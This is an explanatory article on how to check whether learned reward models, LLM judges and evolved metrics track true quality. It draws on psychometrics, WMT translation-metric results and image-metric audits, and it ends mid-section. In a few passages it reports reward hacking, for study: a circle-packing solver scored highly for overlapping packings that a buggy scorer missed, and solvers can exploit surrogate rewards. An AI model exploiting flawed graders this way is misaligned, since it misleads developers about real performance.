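# Validity of learned and evolved evaluation metrics against ground truth

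## What is a learned or evolved metric, and what would make it valid?

An evaluation metric is a rule or model that scores outputs, such as by giving an essay a mark or a piece of code a pass or fail. The simplest metrics compare an output with an answer key. But many AI systems now do work that has no answer key, such as giving medical advice or editing spreadsheets. Their developers increasingly use learned or evolved metrics, which they create by training a model on human preferences, instructing a language model (a program that produces text, like those behind chatbots) to act as a judge, or running an automated search over candidate scoring rules.

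Developers then use the metric to improve another AI system. If that system later does better at its task, this is some evidence that the metric is valid, but usually much weaker evidence than it seems. A valid metric tracks ground truth, the quality its designers want it to measure, such as whether an answer is correct.

### The loop

A solver, the system that does the task, produces outputs. The metric scores them, and the scores determine what carries over to the next round. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The solver takes a task *x* and produces an outcome *y*, which includes the finished product and the record of how the solver made it. A grader, also an agent, returns a numerical score *s* and a written critique *f*. An update program uses both to revise the solver's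 written instructions or, in alternate rounds, the grader's.

In their formalism, *q\**(*x*, *y*) denotes true quality. The ideal solver maximises the expected value of *q\**, while the ideal grader minimises the gap between its evaluations and *q\**. Neither of these two separate optimisation problems can be solved directly, because nobody has access to *q\**, so the loop uses *s* instead. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), an article about another such system, the lead researcher says that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it".

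The scores change different things in different systems. The simplest arrangement is best-of-N selection, in which the solver writes N answers to the same question, the metric scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The solver itself does not change. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats best-of-N as a way of using more computation when the solver is in use, and distinguishes it from training. Developers can also collect the top-scoring answers and train the solver to imitate them. Prompt search uses the scores to choose between rewritten versions of the solver's instructions.

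Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the solver's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the actions that brought reward become more frequent, until it heats the room when it is cold. With a language model, the question corresponds to the room temperature and the answer to switching the heater on or off. The reward usually comes once, for the whole answer.

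The thermostat's reward is a fact about the room, but an essay has no comparable fact to measure, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human ratings, train a model on them and use its estimates as the reward from then on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls this learned reward a surrogate objective and warns that a solver trained hard against an imperfect one may exploit its weaknesses without getting any better. To guard against this, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the solver's behaviour moves away from where it started.

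A metric can also suit one of these uses better than another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a metric ranking every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

### The main kinds of metric

A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number in place of text. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a person preferred. The standard way to fit it, as Liu and colleagues describe, is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

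$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding five points to every answer would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The historical model for this recipe is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. By Lambert's account, its reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then used about 31,000.

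Some reward models are designed to evaluate reasoning. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the correct answer, so a solution that gets there through a mistake still counts as good in training. A process reward model is trained on steps labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, and scores each step separately.

A model acting as judge needs no special training. The developer prompts an existing language model to evaluate an output, often against a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a structured set of criteria for different levels of performance. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided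 by the total positive weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. Some developers use one fixed list of principles for all questions. Others have a model write new criteria for each question, or revise the criteria as the model answering the questions improves.

Researchers can also use search to build a metric from parts. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) evolves combinations of small detectors for drawbacks in an output, training the combinations to agree with ten reference items. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) has a language model propose criteria, adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics, and fits the weights by regression to fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback.

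*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) evolves the code that computes the reward. It keeps a patch to that code only if the patch repairs more of the known cases in which the code's score disagreed with a real-world evaluator.

### Three quantities

The metric's own score is the number it assigns to the solver's outputs. This score nearly always rises when a run works as intended, because the loop selects for higher scores, but it can also rise when a run has gone wrong. In a circle-packing experiment in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, the first version of the scoring code did not check whether circles overlapped or crossed the boundary. The solver got high scores for packings that the real-world evaluator scored as 0. A patch added both checks but left a small tolerance for overlap, which the solver also exploited. When the metric itself changes during a run, a higher score may mean better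 outputs or just a laxer standard. To detect such drift, *Elmes* (2026) freezes a few early outputs, rescores them with each later version of the metric, and looks for large shifts in their scores.

The task score measures how well the improved solver does its task, according to an evaluator outside the loop. The evaluator is a test suite, an answer key or a separate, stronger model, preferably applied to tasks not used in the optimisation.

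Agreement measures how closely a metric's scores match reference judgements, which are recorded verdicts that serve as evidence of ground truth, such as human labels or test results. A researcher obtains a reference judgement for each output in a set, then calculates the agreement using one of several statistics. Measuring agreement doesn't require a solver to improve, and the outputs can be years old.

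Zhang, Li and colleagues computed all of these in one study. They trained small language models on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question, and a judge model scored every answer to give the metric's own scores. After training, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on test questions to produce the task score. To measure agreement, the researchers took answers and verdicts saved during training, had three stronger models vote on whether each answer met each criterion, and counted how often the judge's verdict matched the majority. They found that agreement and task score did not always rise and fall together.

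However, language models supplied both standards of comparison in that study, and GPT-OSS-120B contributed to each. If it shares a blind spot with the judges under test, both numbers will look better than they should, a problem psychologists encountered long ago.

### Criterion validity and construct validity

Psychologists in the 1950s had many tests for traits like anxiety and rigidity but could not observe the traits directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a straightforward way to check such a test. The investigator gives the test to a group of people, obtains an independent measure of what the test should predict (the criterion) for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. This checks criterion validity, which is how well a measure matches a reference standard. A metric's agreement with reference judgements is also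 criterion validity, assessed on outputs instead of people.

The procedure needs subjects with a range of scores, from low to high. A loop that keeps and tests only the subject the metric scores highest produces one pair of numbers, which is not enough to calculate a correlation.

Criterion validity also depends on how good the criterion is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity", based on how a patient counts dots in a figure, against a psychiatrist's ratings. Asked about a patient he rated as rigid, the psychiatrist admits that the man was rather easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it would be arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the truth. When no available criterion is fully adequate, the investigator needs to establish construct validity,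 using the whole pattern of what the test does and does not correlate with as evidence that it measures the intended quality.

A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to validate it. People initially trusted thermometers because the readings tracked what felt hot to the touch, yet today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, a metric that disagrees with human raters is not necessarily wrong. But thermometers became more trusted than touch because of other regularities, such as nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material. A metric would need comparable evidence before anyone should trust it over the raters.

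Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, a different trait, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings mostly reflected the method of asking classmates. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for agreement between methods that are as different as possible (convergent validity) and low correlations with traits the test should not measure (discriminant validity). By that standard, agreement between two language models is weak evidence that their scores are valid. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, and two judges that share this bias will agree whether or not the longer answers are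 correct.

Ryan and colleagues test learned metrics for both kinds of validity. They measure criterion validity by rank correlation with human labels. For construct validity, they alter outputs and calculate sensitivity, the share of deliberately worsened outputs whose score drops, and stability, which is 1 minus the average change in score when a rewording leaves quality intact. These seem like sensible minimum requirements, but a loop eventually needs stronger ones, because a good solver's errors are subtler than deliberate damage. Gao and colleagues point out that a weak solver may fail in obvious ways while a stronger one produces plausible outputs whose errors take closer inspection to find.

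### Downstream validity, and an invented example

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on the evaluation of language technology from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the papers' complaints into 22 concerns. One is downstream validity, which asks whether gains on a metric translate into better performance on the end task or into practical usefulness. A rising task score appears to demonstrate this kind of validity. The review also includes weak correspondence with human judgements under downstream validity, but the two are worth separating for a metric inside a loop, because a system can improve for reasons that have little to do with the metric's scores.

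Suppose a prompt solves 60 of 100 test tasks. A language model writes twenty new versions of it, the metric scores them, and the developer adopts the one with the highest score, which solves 70. The system has improved by ten points. But if the twenty versions solve 69 tasks on average, picking one at random would have gained nine points in expectation, so the metric's selection added only one.

Even that one point could be luck. If the number of tasks solved varies across the rewrites with a standard deviation of four, a random pick would solve 70 or more roughly four times in ten. But the small gain doesn't show that the metric is bad, either. If the best of the twenty rewrites solves exactly 70, no other choice could have done better, and there was little to gain over a random pick. If the best solves 80, selecting by the metric missed nearly all of the possible gain. The rise from 60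 to 70 is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer would have to test the nineteen rewrites that the loop threw away. The developer could then measure agreement by checking whether the metric's ranking of all twenty follows the number of tasks each one solves.

Published comparisons sometimes isolate part of the metric's contribution. In *EvoGuard* (2026), an agent rewrites its own stored instructions after every task, and a trained selector decides whether each new version should replace the old one. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 56.5% of the time with the selector and 45.5% of the time when it adopted every rewrite. Both arms used the same rewriting method, so the 11-point gain comes from rejecting some rewrites, though not necessarily all of it comes from choosing the right ones to reject. Adopting every rewrite lets the instructions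 drift, and rejecting the same share at random would also have slowed that drift.

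## How is agreement with reference judgements measured?

If the developer tested all twenty rewrites of that prompt, each rewrite would have a score from the metric and a count of solved tasks. Researchers have several ways to reduce these pairs of numbers to a single measure of agreement, and the choice can affect which of two metrics looks better.

### Six statistics on five outputs

Suppose a person rates five answers from 0 to 10, and two metrics score the same answers on the same scale.

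| Answer | Person | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| R | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| S | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| T | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Metric A correctly identifies P as the one terrible answer but ranks the other four in the wrong order. Metric B scores P much too high but ranks the other four correctly.

Accuracy is the share of outputs on which the metric's verdict matches the reference verdict. Turning scores into verdicts requires a cutoff, so here a score of 5 or more counts as a pass. A then matches the person on all five answers. B matches on three, because it passes P (a false positive) and fails Q (a false negative).

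Accuracy flatters a metric when one verdict is much more common than the other. The person passed four of the five answers, so a metric that passed everything would be 80% accurate without examining anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance, if the metric and the person each passed answers at random at their own pass rates. The metric that passes everything has a kappa of 0. B and the person both pass four answers in five, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B's kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, which is worse than chance.

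Both of these statistics ignore how far a score lies above or below the pass mark. Pearson correlation uses the full scores. With $m_i$ for the metric's score on output *i* and $h_i$ for the person's,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Each term in the numerator multiplies two distances from an average, so a single extreme output can dominate the result. P lies 4.4 points below both the person's average and A's, so it supplies 19.4 of the 21.2 in A's numerator.

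Spearman correlation replaces the scores with ranks and then applies the same formula. When there are no ties it simplifies to $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the gap between an output's two ranks. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of outputs. Five answers make ten pairs, and each pair is concordant if the metric and the person order it the same way and discordant if they don't. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

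$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{C}{C + D}$$

Without ties, tau is just twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so these two always rank metrics in the same order.

| Statistic | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.60 |
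| Pairwise agreement | 60% | 80% |

A does better on accuracy, kappa and Pearson correlation, and B does better on the rest, though none of these statistics is wrong. A is the better choice for a developer who wants to block terrible answers. B is better for best-of-N selection, which uses only the top score, because it would pick T, the person's favourite, while A would pick R, their third choice.

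The range of quality among the outputs matters as much as the formula. Removing P from the test lowers A's Pearson correlation from 0.73 to −0.60 and raises B's from 0.41 to 0.99. Real test sets have many more than five outputs, so one answer can't change the result this much, but a large group of terrible answers can.

### Single outputs or whole systems

Researchers have tested metrics against human ratings for longest in machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which teams submit metrics and the organisers compare the metrics' scores with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation, then scored it from 0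 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

The organisers measure agreement at two levels. At the segment level, they check whether a metric picks the better of two translations of the same passage. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test and check whether the metric picks the better system. Errors that vary at random from passage to passage mostly cancel out in the average, so a metric can be unreliable on single passages and still rank systems well. This is roughly what happened in 2025:

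| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 (rank 1) | 0.489 (rank 18) |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of meaning to a human translation | 0.791 (rank 4) | 0.558 (rank 1) |
| chrF | shared character sequences with a human translation | 0.789 (rank 4) | 0.554 (rank 2) |
| sentinel-cand | reads the translation only | 0.572 (rank 16) | 0.494 (rank 17) |

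When a metric is used inside a loop, whether segment-level or system-level agreement matters depends on what the loop chooses between. Best-of-N picks among answers to one question, which is a segment-level decision. Choosing between two prompts by their average score over many tasks is closer to a system-level decision. A developer who reads that a judge has 85% agreement with people should check which level was measured before relying on the judge for either kind of decision.

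From 2021 to 2023, WMT's system-level statistic was the pairwise accuracy of Kocmi et al. (2021), the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the annotators put in the same order. It counts a hair's-breadth difference the same as a huge one. If annotators can barely separate two systems, a metric that calls the pair the other way gets no credit at all, though it has hardly disagreed with them. Soft pairwise accuracy, which replaced it in 2024, compares degrees of certainty:

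$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\right)$$

The value $p^h_{ij}$ comes from a one-sided significance test on the human scores of systems *i* and *j*, and $p^m_{ij}$ comes from the same test on the metric's scores. If the human value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55, pairwise accuracy gives 0 because the values fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but the soft version gives 0.90. If the values are 0.02 and 0.40, pairwise accuracy gives 1 because the order is right, but the soft version gives 0.62 because the human scores are much stronger evidence for that order than the metric's scores are.

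The change hardly affected the 2025 scores, moving no metric by more than 0.033. But the soft version sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the older version, so it gets more information from the same ratings.

Neither statistic shows how large a gain on the metric must be before people would notice it. Lavie and colleagues estimated this separately. For BLEU, a 2002 metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, a lead of 0.87 points gives an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant on BLEU, but an 80% chance that annotators would see a significant difference requires a lead of 3.0 points. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the corresponding leads are 1.5 and 6.1 points. A gain can therefore be statistically significant on the metric but several times too small for a developer to rely on human readers seeing it.

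The choice of systems also affects the result. Some of the translation systems in the contest had been tuned to score well on particular metrics. When the organisers removed those systems, the system-level figure for COMET22, a metric trained on human ratings, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figure for GPT-4.1 barely changed.

### Metrics that cannot see the answer

The WMT contest's organisers include deliberately limited "sentinel" metrics to find out how much credit a metric can get without properly evaluating translations. One of them, sentinel-src, predicts quality from the source passage alone. Another, sentinel-cand, uses only the translation, so it can assess fluency but not correctness.

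A metric that uses only the source text can score surprisingly well when researchers pool translations of different passages. Hard passages tend to get worse translations, so predicting difficulty is a way of predicting quality. But such a metric can't help anyone choose between two translations of the same passage. WMT therefore compares only translations of the same passage, as Perrella et al. (2024) recommend. Sentinel-src, a source-only metric, gives every translation of a passage the same score, and under this rule it gets 0.193 at the segment level, near the bottom of the table.

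Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels rank low throughout, as they should. This seems too generous to the segment-level results, where Sentinel-cand scores 0.494. That is slightly above GPT-4.1, which, unlike the sentinel, has access to the source. Either GPT-4.1 was poor at comparing single passages, or fluency alone accounts for much of what the statistic rewards. In both cases, a segment-level score of about 0.49 isn't evidence that a metric checks meaning.

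### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 contest for eight language directions. The segment-level statistic was new and came from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), which proposed computing a Pearson correlation on the differences between two translations' scores rather than on the scores themselves, so that a large difference in quality counts for more than a trivial one.

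COMET22 scored higher than chrF at the segment level, 0.610 to 0.601, but lower at the system level, 0.862 to 0.890. Language models prompted as judges now led at both levels, with Gemini 3.6 Flash scoring 0.736 by segment and 0.924 by system. Judge models may have fixed their segment-level weakness within a year, but the statistic and the languages changed as well.

The Tencent team also compared its own judge-based metric with ten annotators on 651 translations. The metric was far more consistent. When it scored the same translation ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points on average, against 15.6 across the annotators. However, it picked the translation that experts' revised scores favoured in only 60% of pairs, compared with 55% for the average annotator. That is a respectable result for a hard comparison, but the metric's consistency mostly meant that it repeated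 the same verdicts, whether or not they were right.

### Ties

Human raters often give two outputs the same score, especially when they find no errors in either, but a metric that produces scores with many decimal places almost never does. Pairwise agreement leaves out tied pairs, so it doesn't test whether the metric gives equally good outputs the same score.

Deutsch et al. (2023) proposed counting a correctly predicted tie as a success:

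$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where $T_{both}$ is the number of pairs that the metric and the people both score as equal. On its own, this would punish any metric with fine-grained scores. They therefore added tie calibration, which treats a metric's scores as equal whenever they differ by less than some threshold, and picks the threshold that gives that metric its highest accuracy. WMT used this statistic at the segment level in 2025. Since each pair now has three possible outcomes, 50% is no longer the chance level, and GPT-4.1's 0.489 does not mean that it did worse than a coin.

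How ties are treated can change which metric ranks first. In *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026) compared 73 metrics with the choices 20 people made when shown pairs of underwater photographs. VisualQuality-R1, a model that generates a written score for an image, gave both photographs the same score in 22% of the pairs. When those pairs were excluded, it had the highest agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.44. When a tie counted as half a correct choice, it dropped to fifth with an accuracy of 69%, and LIQE ranked first with 72%.

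### Detecting bad captions or ranking good ones

Image captioning shows how much a wide range of quality can inflate agreement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, audited six sets of human ratings used to test captioning metrics. In the three recent sets, about a quarter of the entries have the lowest possible score, mostly because the caption doesn't belong to the image. In one older set, the share is 88%.

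Any pair of captions with different human ratings is one of two kinds. Either one caption has the lowest score and the other doesn't, or both are above the lowest score. Kendall's tau adds up the results on both kinds, and the audit separates them exactly:

$$\tau_{all} = w_{det}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{rank}\,\tau_{above}$$

AUC is the probability that a caption from the better group outscores one from the lowest group, and $\tau_{above}$ is Kendall's tau among the better captions only. The weights are

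$$w_{det} = \frac{2m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{n_L n_A}{n^2}, \qquad w_{rank} = \frac{m(m_A-1)}{(m-1)m_A}\cdot\frac{n_A^2}{n^2}$$

where $n_L$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of captions at and above the lowest score, *n* is their total, and $m$ and $m_A$ count the distinct human scores among all captions and among the better ones. (The formula uses a version of tau adjusted for rating scales with few levels.) The metric does not appear in the weights at all. They depend only on the make-up of the test set.

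The ten pairs formed by the five answers above split the same way. Four of them involve the terrible answer P. A gets all four right but gets more of the other six wrong than right, so it scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. B gets as many of the four right as wrong and gets the other six right, so it scores 0 + 0.6 = 0.6.

On Polaris, one of the recent sets, the weights are 0.45 for detection and 0.55 for ranking. The best metric there is a general model that reads both images and text, prompted to act as a judge. Its AUC is 0.967, so detection contributes 0.45 × 0.934 = 0.42. Its tau among the better captions is about 0.33, which contributes 0.18. Detecting plainly wrong captions accounts for 70% of the total of 0.60, so the total overstates agreement on the better captions. Across the six test sets, detection accounts for 61% to 97% of the best metric's tau.

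Mismatched captions are easy to detect. On two of the recent sets, Zhang and colleagues could separate them with an AUC of 0.98 by checking how similar each caption was to captions that people had written for the same image, without looking at the image. Recent metrics all detect mismatched captions about equally well, but they differ by more than ten points of tau (on a scale of 100) in ranking the better captions. The combined figure hides much of that difference and even reverses some comparisons. CLIP-S, which measures how well a caption matches an image, beats the simple word-overlap metric BLEU-1 on all three recent sets, but loses to it on all three when the lowest-scored captions are left out.

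A competent solver rarely writes a caption for the wrong image, so the loop uses its metric mostly to rank captions for the right one. In that ranking, a tau of 0.33 corresponds to ordering about two pairs in three correctly.

Some failures are hard for metrics to detect. In the 2025 WMT contest, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, and annotators rated these translations below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could flag them, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A second annotator scored 86% on Serbian, and the best metric scored 74%. TASER-No-Ref, a reasoning model, scored 23%, while COMETKiwi22 scored 55%, even though TASER-No-Ref was in the second-highest group for ranking systems and COMETKiwi22 was in the 18th. Testing only one of these abilities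 would therefore have given the wrong order for the other.

The captioning audit also found that some metrics had been trained on entries from the test set. The training set of one collection, Spica, contains 68% of the entries in the Polaris test set, nearly always with identical ratings. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by retraining Pearl, a metric originally trained on Spica, with and without the shared entries. Pearl scored 61.3 on Polaris with the shared entries, which would have ranked it first, and 57.6 without them, which ranked it twelfth. The advantage on shared entries grew from 2.5 points after one pass through the training data to 10.4 points in later passes, while scores on all other entries stayed level, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Another metric, DENEB, gained less than a point from its own overlap with the test set. Its training data contain each shared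 caption once, whereas Spica contains each about six times.

### Ratings from one laboratory

Memorised test items are only one reason agreement can be high on familiar data. The underwater audit by Singh and colleagues measures how a metric performs on images and ratings collected by somebody else.

Underwater photographs lose contrast and red light, and researchers compare methods for restoring them. Real underwater scenes have no perfect version to compare the results with, so researchers rely on metrics. The audit tested 73 of these metrics against four published sets of ratings, covering 12,360 images of 1,160 scenes, and against a new study of 32 photographs in which people made 1,920 choices between a raw photograph and an edited one. It compared only versions of the same scene, for the same reason that WMT compares translations of the same passage.

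For each pair of images, the audit checked whether the metric and the people chose the same one, and computed kappa over all pairs. Five of the metrics had been trained on one of the published sets:

| Metric | Its own training set | A later set from the same laboratory | Sets from other laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIQAVSI | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| NR-UIQA | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
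| NMFC | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| QUIQ | 0.70 | none | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| NUIQ | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

A kappa of 0.92 means the metric chooses the same image as people in roughly 96% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.31 means roughly 66%. UIQAVSI has the highest agreement on its own training set but does no better than the others elsewhere. The drop from 0.92 to 0.61 reflects whatever was specific to the training images. The further drop to below 0.20 reflects what was specific to the laboratory, which could include its choice of restoration methods, raters or instructions. Removing photographs that appear in more than one set changed kappa by at most 0.02, so they don't explain the pattern.

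The usual check of holding back part of a dataset for testing would not cover the second step. If a developer collects ratings of one solver's outputs, trains a metric on half of them and tests it on the other half, both halves still come from the same laboratory.

No metric did well on all five sets. Q-Align, a general vision-language model never trained on underwater ratings, did best, but its lowest kappa was 0.23. The median kappa between pairs of raters in the new study was 0.41, though this is a rough benchmark because the raters were a small group at one university.

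Kappa's correction for chance depends on how chance is defined. In the new study, much of the agreement came from knowing which kinds of edit people like. Someone who ignored the photographs and gave the majority's answer for each type of edit would reach a kappa of 0.49, higher than any metric's. When the audit computed chance separately within each type of edit, agreement between two raters fell to 0.13, and LIQE's was 0.15. The uncorrected figure is the useful one for choosing a type of edit, but the metrics and the raters agreed little on whether a particular photograph came out well.

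### What ordinary outputs leave untested

All these statistics describe only the outputs in the test set. Even without sampling error or disputed labels, they can miss a weakness in the metric that none of those outputs exposes. One remedy is to create outputs whose quality is known in advance. Ryan and colleagues did this for AutoMetrics with sensitivity and stability tests, which check that damaging an output lowers its score and that harmless edits leave the score unchanged.

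A language model devised ways to make outputs worse for each kind of task, and these were then applied. The harmless edits came from a fixed list that included rephrasing, reordering and swapping in synonyms. Sensitivity and stability scores need to be read together, because a metric that gives every output the same score is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity, and one that keeps its scores within a narrow range will look stable whatever it measures.

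On three tasks (simplifying sentences, answering as a chatbot and planning trips), the metrics scored deliberately damaged outputs lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Their scores were also more stable than randomly drawn ones on all three tasks. The metrics were evidently much worse at telling which of two ordinary outputs people prefer. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, Kendall's tau with human ratings was between 0.32 and 0.37 on the same tasks, which means ordering about two pairs in three correctly if there are no ties. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller judge, tau was close to zero for the travel plans.

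Neither test checks for changes that raise the score without improving the output, though an optimised solver is likely to find such changes. Singh and colleagues tested for them directly. UCIQE, one of the two standard underwater metrics, is a fixed formula that gives higher scores for varied colour, contrast and saturation. When the researchers sharpened photographs and raised their saturation and contrast twenty times over, the edited versions received 1% of the votes against the raw photographs, but UCIQE scored every edited version higher.

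Fooling learned metrics took a subtler attack. For five of them, the researchers calculated which tiny pixel changes would raise the score fastest and applied ten rounds of these to a raw photograph, without changing any colour value by more than 2 levels out of 255. In all 150 scenes and on all five metrics, the altered photograph outscored the restoration that people had rated best. Before the attack, the raw photograph had outscored that restoration in 2% to 66% of scenes, depending on the metric and the dataset.

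A metric can resist this kind of manipulation and still agree poorly with human judgements. The researchers also tried six simple edits, such as adding noise or boosting contrast. NMFC was one of only eight metrics that did not score any of these edits above people's favourite restoration in more than half of the scenes, but its kappa with human choices in the study of 32 photographs was 0.01.

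## How many reference judgements are needed, and how far can they be trusted?

Those audits tested metrics against thousands of human ratings. A developer building a metric for a new task usually has far fewer, such as the ten reference items in *Who Grades the Grader?*. A small, fixed set of reference items used to select or check a metric is called an anchor set.

### What ten labels can establish

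Suppose a metric gives the right verdict on 9 of 10 anchor items. One common measure of the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed agreement, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96. For 9 of 10, the interval is about 60% to 98%. The metric could be nearly perfect, or it could be wrong four times in ten. With 90 of 100 the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%, and with 900 of 1,000 to between 88% and 92%.

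If one metric's true rate of agreement with the reference judgements is 80% and another's is 85%, a developer needs a separate set of about 900 labelled outputs for each metric to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both metrics score the same outputs and give different verdicts on 15% of them, about 470 labelled outputs are enough.

These figures assume that every label brings independent information, which isn't so when several outputs answer the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey the errors of automatic checkers in reinforcement learning, and one study they cover found that a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. A standard formula from survey sampling converts *k* labels with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

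$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Eight labels with a correlation of 0.53 carry as much information as 1.7 independent labels, so a set of 800 labels, covering eight answers to each of 100 questions, would carry as much as about 170. Labelling one answer to each of 800 questions requires the same number of labels and gives the developer much more information about the metric.

### Why the set that selects a metric cannot certify it

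A search over many candidate metrics makes a high score on the anchor set easier to reach by luck. If a metric guesses at random on ten pass-or-fail items, there are 1,024 equally likely results. One of them is a perfect score and ten of them have a single mistake, so the chance of 9 or more right is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. With fifty such metrics, the chance that at least one of them does this well is

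$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{11}{1024}\right)^{50} \approx 0.42$$

Real candidates are usually better than guessing, but the best of them can still score well above its true accuracy by luck. If each of fifty candidates is right 70% of the time, there is a 76% chance that at least one gets all ten items right. The developer would keep that one, and on ten new items it would get seven right on average. Both calculations assume that the candidates are independent. Variants of the same candidate share many of their mistakes, which makes a high score by luck less likely, though a long search may also try far more than fifty candidates.

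The winning metric's score on the anchor set reflects both quality and luck, and the search selects for both. Separating them requires labels that were not used in the search, so the developer can hold back a second set and score the finished metric on it once. If the result is disappointing and the developer resumes the search and tests the next winner on the same items, the second set becomes another anchor set.

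### Combining a few labels with many scores

Labels are expensive and metric scores are nearly free, so a developer can supplement a small set of labels with many metric scores to estimate the solver's true success rate. Even a biased metric can help if the developer can estimate its bias.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos et al. introduced in 2023, uses a small labelled sample to do this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write out the estimate for pass-or-fail verdicts:

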